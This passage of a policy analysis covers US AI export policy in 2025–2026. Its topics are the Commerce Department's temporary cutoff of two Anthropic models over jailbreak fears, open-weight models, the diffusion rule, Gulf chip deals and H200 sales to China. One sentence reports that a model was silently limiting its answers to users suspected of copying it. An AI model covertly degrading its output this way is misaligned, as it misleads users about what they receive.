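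Froman doubted that allies could achieve independence in AI. By his figures, the United States hosts about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for everyone else. Europe was proud of investing some $47 billion in AI infrastructure, but American companies planned to spend at least $650 billion in 2026 alone. He thought the closest that allies might come to independence was something like Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, an American service with a European board and staff that operates only in Europe.

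This helps the export program, at least for some years, since countries that resent depending on America may have to keep doing so. But Froman, a former US trade representative, also warned that these countries could cause a lot of friction. If every government writes its own AI rules, an American company will need lawyers and perhaps a different product for each country.

The administration did adjust its tone in India, where Michael Kratsios, who helped write the plan, offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" (Kerry, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). Twenty-four governments have also joined Pax Silica, a declaration on cooperating over AI supply chains. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of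 AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). These efforts treat allies more as partners than the plan's rhetoric did, and they partly answer Duffy's criticism.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

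The administration had a serious reason for restricting the models. Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring those safeguards. Unauthorized people had also reportedly gained access to restricted models. If a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals and power companies use, a short interruption may be justified to make sure the safeguards work. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how officials first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on June 30. The interruption was short, and Fable was back worldwide by July 1.

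The foreign reaction was less forgiving. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and "build out and diversify". This is probably more worrying for American exporters than an angry speech would have been, because Carney concluded that Canada should have alternatives without accusing Washington of bad faith.

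Ferren, who is outside the digital program, argued against the order in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. He argued that allies will not adopt American AI and give up China's if Washington may restrict it without warning or coordination. He also blamed Anthropic, which had apologized the day before the order because Fable was silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. Customers who cannot tell whether a model's answers are being limited have a reason to look elsewhere, whoever is responsible.

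Ferren also thought the order was bad for security, because each week without the models used up some of the head start the White House had wanted to give defenders. He accepted that some restrictions would be necessary, but wanted the government and the labs to decide on them together, openly and consistently.

Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution compared the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Kerry was acting secretary of commerce at the time. President Barack Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. His administration later declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but European distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the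 United States. On Kerry's account, restoring the models after two weeks would not be enough to regain trust.

Kerry had some evidence that countries were already looking for alternatives. He counted 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, and quoted the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who called the cutoff "another wake-up call". But most of those projects must have begun before June, so they reflect an existing desire for independence more than the effect of the order. The Qatar agreement also came five months later, so at least one government was still willing to depend on American technology. Chips may be a special case, though, because a country can usually keep running the ones in its own data center after a quarrel with Washington, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable when the company switched it off.

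The episode was also a not very reassuring answer to Brandt's question from the year before. The government had no agreed procedure for a model that seemed too dangerous, so it fell back on export controls, a tool for keeping technology away from foreigners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

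Anthropic then promised to let federal experts test its frontier models before release. It also proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The promise advances the Action Plan's recommendation that government and companies evaluate models together, and the proposal could provide the agreed thresholds that Brandt found missing, though both depend on the companies' cooperation.

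### Open-weight models

An open-weight model avoids the problem that Carney described, because neither the developer nor the US government can switch it off once a customer has downloaded it. The administration had other reasons for encouraging such models. Start-ups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, academics can study them closely, and a bank or ministry can use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company. If the world's researchers and businesses build on American open-weight models, those models could become global standards. The plan lets developers decide whether to release their models.

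Horowitz counted this among the plan's good points, but Mallaby considered it the clearest sign of what was wrong. He thought Biden had tried to balance three goals: staying ahead of China, spreading AI through the economy and reducing its risks, whereas Trump was pursuing the first two at the expense of the third. He worried that some people who adapt open-weight models might want to mass-produce deepfakes or build weapons.

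Horowitz and Mallaby disagreed mainly about how to interpret the facts. Mallaby acknowledged that open models speed up adoption and help the United States compete with China, which also embraces them. He noted that Biden's officials had avoided limiting open models and had hinted that a later administration might have to revisit the question. Horowitz considered this restraint a sensible policy shared by both parties, while Mallaby thought both parties had put off a difficult decision.

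Who is right probably depends on how capable the model is. If a model can summarize documents or write routine software, the benefits Horowitz had in mind seem much larger than the risks. But if Fable had been an open-weight model, the government could not have withdrawn it in June while it checked the safeguards, and users could have tried to remove those safeguards on their own computers. The plan does not distinguish between weaker and stronger models.

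Even a strict American limit would work only temporarily, because Chinese developers could release their own models whatever the U.S. government decided. Ferren cited estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind the best American ones.

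## Chip exports: from the diffusion rule to sales to China

Governments have a better chance of stopping exports of chips than of AI models, because chips have to be shipped and models can be downloaded. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire wrote that China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, but is far behind in AI hardware. If hardware is America's one large advantage, as he argues, the choice of who may buy American chips probably matters more to the race with China than any other export decision.

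### How the diffusion rule worked

A Net Politics post of January 13, 2025, CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025), explained the diffusion rule on the day Biden's officials released it. They wanted to make it easier to sell American AI to most of the world while keeping the most advanced technology from China. The Commerce Department therefore put every country into one of three groups:

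- Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, were mostly exempt.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.
- All other countries, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, could buy chips within limits.

Countries outside the embargoed group could import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips without counting them toward any cap. Beyond that, a country in the middle group could normally import up to 50,000. A company that met strict security standards and won the Commerce Department's approval, or "validation", could buy up to 320,000 over two years for data centers in a particular country. Biden's officials chose these limits so that a buyer could train a model about a year behind the best.

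Companies based in the United States or a close ally could win a broader validation that let them buy as many chips as they liked. But an American company had to keep at least 50 percent of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least 75 percent in the United States and close allies combined. It could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

For example, such a company with a million identical chips must keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and its close allies combined. It can send the other 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 to any one country, so it would need at least four countries to place them all. It could not move its largest data centers to the Gulf, no matter how cheap electricity is there.

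Companies also needed a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's officials exempted open-weight models and planned to raise the threshold as open-weight models improved, since there is little point in restricting a closed model when anyone can download one that is at least as good.

Biden's officials also tried to use the rule to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips they could not buy. The companies could legally use the chips in someone else's data center in Southeast Asia or the Middle East, as TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had done.

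Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, argued that the caps were so low that Huawei would use Chinese subsidies to take over whole markets, as it had with 5G. Others replied that Huawei was struggling to make good AI chips in large numbers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought his company could meet the security standards. Smaller cloud companies might have found that harder, and Vance made the same complaint about regulation in general.

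A post on CFR's Net Politics blog said David Sacks and other Trump officials might keep the diffusion rule if they saw it as a way to compete with China, or drop it if they saw it as a burden on American companies. They might also keep only its limits on renting.

### The rescission and the Gulf deals

Trump's officials mostly saw the diffusion rule as a burden, but when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rescission in May 2025, it also complained of diplomatic damage. That complaint was reasonable, because the rule put India and Israel, both important American partners, in the same group as countries that Washington had much less reason to trust.

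In *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), CFR president Michael Froman, who is not part of the digital program, described an early result of the change. During Trump's Middle East tour that May, his administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import potentially more than a million advanced chips. Under the diffusion rule, a validated Gulf company could have bought at most 320,000 in two years.

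There is a good case for these deals. Companies building data centers in the United States struggle to get permits and electricity, whereas the Gulf states have plenty of money and energy, and their regulators are accommodating. The Gulf states will probably build large data centers whatever Washington does. If they use American chips, Chinese suppliers lose customers who could have helped them grow.

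The danger is that China will get some of the chips, or access to them. Froman noted that Chinese companies had already used shell companies to reach advanced American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. The Emirati AI company G42 relied on Huawei and other Chinese suppliers until the US government made it give up its Chinese hardware as a condition of a Microsoft investment in 2024. The case supports both sides, because it shows how close Gulf companies had been to China and what Washington can demand in exchange for American technology.

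Froman expected the Gulf states to use American technology "for now", but was unsure whether that would tie them to the United States for long.

### A partial replacement

BIS had promised to replace the diffusion rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, warned in May that controlling chips country by country would only move smuggling from Southeast Asia to elsewhere, perhaps India or Latin America. Officials might eventually tire of this and return to something like the diffusion rule.

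By November 2026, American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

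BIS then issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and told BIS to issue it, according to BIS (2026). Exporters now need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same rule created the license requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Companies with sales already under way there have 90 days to get a license (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

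By early December, BIS had also formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The new controls are much narrower because they do not cap how many chips most countries can buy. But they again treat some non-embargoed countries as risky, favor American companies and restrict renting. Carnegie's forecast seems accurate so far, including its guess about Latin America. The Net Politics author was also right that the limits on renting might outlast the rest, though the administration first dropped them and took eighteen months to restore similar ones.

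### The case for selling to China

Those who favor selling chips to China argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Huawei then gets the money and experience it needs to improve, while Chinese programmers learn to work without American chips. On this view, export controls speed up the rise of a Chinese rival. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the American ban had been achieving "exactly what China wanted". It also notes that the H200 uses a design first released in 2022 and is less powerful than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so China would get good American chips but not the best ones.

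Trump began by allowing Nvidia, in July 2025, to sell China the H20, a degraded version of the H200, provided the US government received 15 percent of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. The reversal came just before the Action Plan, which called for denying adversaries American computing power. Rush Doshi pointed out this tension in his entry for Brandt and colleagues, and asked whether the sale was an exception or a sign of a more permissive policy.

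On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the U.S. government. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the administration later collected the 25 percent as a tariff by having them pass through the United States on their way to China.

The next day, Adam Segal, the digital program's director, moderated a CFR press briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. All four speakers, McGuire, Doshi, Jessica Brandt and Michael Horowitz, opposed the decision. Segal mostly asked questions, but he made sure they answered the argument of Sacks, who, in Segal's summary, wanted to "flood the zone" with American technology.

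McGuire said this was "completely the right approach", but he defines the American stack as American chips in American clouds running American models. Chips that Nvidia sells to Alibaba may power a Chinese cloud running models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That would help a competing stack, and perhaps allow China to offer it abroad. The Action Plan's full-stack export program fits McGuire's definition better than the H200 sales do.

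Horowitz doubted that American companies could drive out Chinese chipmakers by selling in China. He said this approach had failed in every other product category for two or three decades, because China uses subsidies and stolen intellectual property to keep its leading companies alive.

### Whether Huawei can catch up

McGuire estimated that an H200 is more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. He calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, they would at least triple the AI computing power the country could add that year.

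CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), published by Doshi's China initiative, compares the total computing power that Nvidia and Huawei produce by multiplying the number of chips each company makes by the power of each chip. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would produce only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In the same generous scenario, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027, but the figure falls to 2 percent because Nvidia is improving its chips and expanding production much faster.

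The forecast is strong evidence that Huawei was not about to replace Nvidia, but weaker evidence about later years, since it ends in 2027 and relies on the companies' own plans. Horowitz accepted that export controls encourage innovation and substitutes, but said they "generally buy you time". CFR's Zongyuan Zoe Liu thought imposing controls and then relaxing them had pushed China toward self-reliance and taught it that Washington would back down.

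A lot therefore depends on how valuable the extra time is. Horowitz thought the best defense of the sale was that no single chip is likely to decide the AI race if it lasts a generation. McGuire suggested that the sale would also make sense if AI turned out not to matter much, but the administration can hardly use that defense while calling AI dominance a national goal.

Horowitz still opposed the sale, partly because military competition could peak much sooner than commercial competition. A delay of a few years could therefore matter a great deal in a war, even if it might not matter much in a long commercial race. Many American military leaders believe that China's president, Xi Jinping, wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, and research suggests that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia chips.

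Trump had also suggested that the sale would create jobs. Doshi replied that TSMC makes chips for both countries in the same Taiwanese factories, and demand already exceeds supply. Nvidia could sell the same chips to American customers, so selling to China would add little revenue.

McGuire also worried about the effect on allies. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales to China of the machines needed to make advanced chips. He recalled that before they agreed to this, they asked why they should give up those sales if China could buy finished chips from American companies. The United States answered by restricting its own chip sales first, in October 2022. Selling the H200 undermines that answer, and better machines would help China for longer than a shipment of chips would.

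Brandt thought that if the administration wanted revenue and Chinese dependence, it should rent computing power to China instead of selling chips. Washington could then cut off access at any time and bargain over each renewal, and American cloud companies and chipmakers would both earn money. She did not expect renting to stop China from developing its own chips.

The weakness of Brandt's idea is that a rented chip can train a Chinese model as well as a purchased one. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. An export lawyer told the outlet that some of this training may have happened in data centers outside China. Washington might at least find American cloud companies easier to supervise than a company like Megaspeed. The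 November rule moves toward such supervision by requiring foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify the users.

### The January 2026 regulation

The administration turned Trump's announcement into a regulation in January 2026. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now consider license applications for H200s and equivalent chips case by case, where they previously presumed denial.

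The conditions address several of the critics' objections. For each type of chip, a company may send China no more than half the number it ships to American customers for use in the United States. It must certify that the Chinese orders will not delay American ones and that nobody will use the chips for military or intelligence purposes. The US government will still usually refuse exports to Chinese-owned data centers outside China.

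In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire called the policy "strategically incoherent". He argued that applying its conditions strictly would block most or all sales, while applying them loosely would protect no one. To sell to Tencent, for example, an exporter would have to certify that the company could reliably keep China's armed forces from using the chips, even though the Defense Department lists Tencent as a Chinese military company. The Commerce Department would have few ways to prove such a certification false. McGuire preferred the regulation to unconditional sales, but thought the United States should sell China no AI chips.

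He estimated that the cap would allow about one million H200s, plus perhaps another million of the older H100s. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives a similar figure of about 890,000 for H200s and their AMD equivalents. McGuire calculated that a million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250 percent over what Chinese chips alone would provide.

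That is a much larger effect per chip than he estimated in December, when he said three million H200s would "at least triple" what China could add. The December figure was a minimum, and the difference presumably comes from his assumptions about Chinese production. Outside estimates of that production in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 400,000 finished chips. McGuire is probably right that a million H200s would make a big difference, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

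He was also concerned about the precedent. He estimated that if the administration applied the same 50 percent formula to Blackwell chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them and increase the computing power it installed that year more than tenfold.

### What China bought

China received far fewer chips than the regulation allowed. Nvidia had shipped its first H200s there by late August 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). It sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, then halted the sales. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. She had just replaced Jensen Huang, who resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

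Beijing had already been limiting imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but about 600,000 H200 chips remained in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. CFR's December analysis considered a scenario in which four companies received 750,000 each.

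How much of the gap Chinese chipmakers filled is harder to determine. The same analysis forecast that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million under more generous assumptions. According to Huawei's own plans, its new 2026 chips would be less powerful than its best existing one. Meanwhile, Chinese companies' demand for computing power kept growing.

Doshi had explained at CFR's briefing why Beijing might turn down chips it needed. After China refused the H20, Trump offered the much better H200, so it made sense to refuse again and hope for Blackwell. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, has a simpler explanation, that Beijing wants to create demand for its own chip industry. Both motives may be at work, but the first implies that China would welcome Blackwell chips, while the second suggests it would limit those imports too.

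The flood of chips into China that McGuire feared had not arrived by late 2026, more because Beijing kept them out than because of the American safeguards. Beijing's restrictions also prevented the administration from making China dependent on Nvidia's chips, as it had hoped to do. Nvidia seemed able to manage without the Chinese market. Kress told investors that a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's overall revenue, which supports Doshi's argument that Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere.
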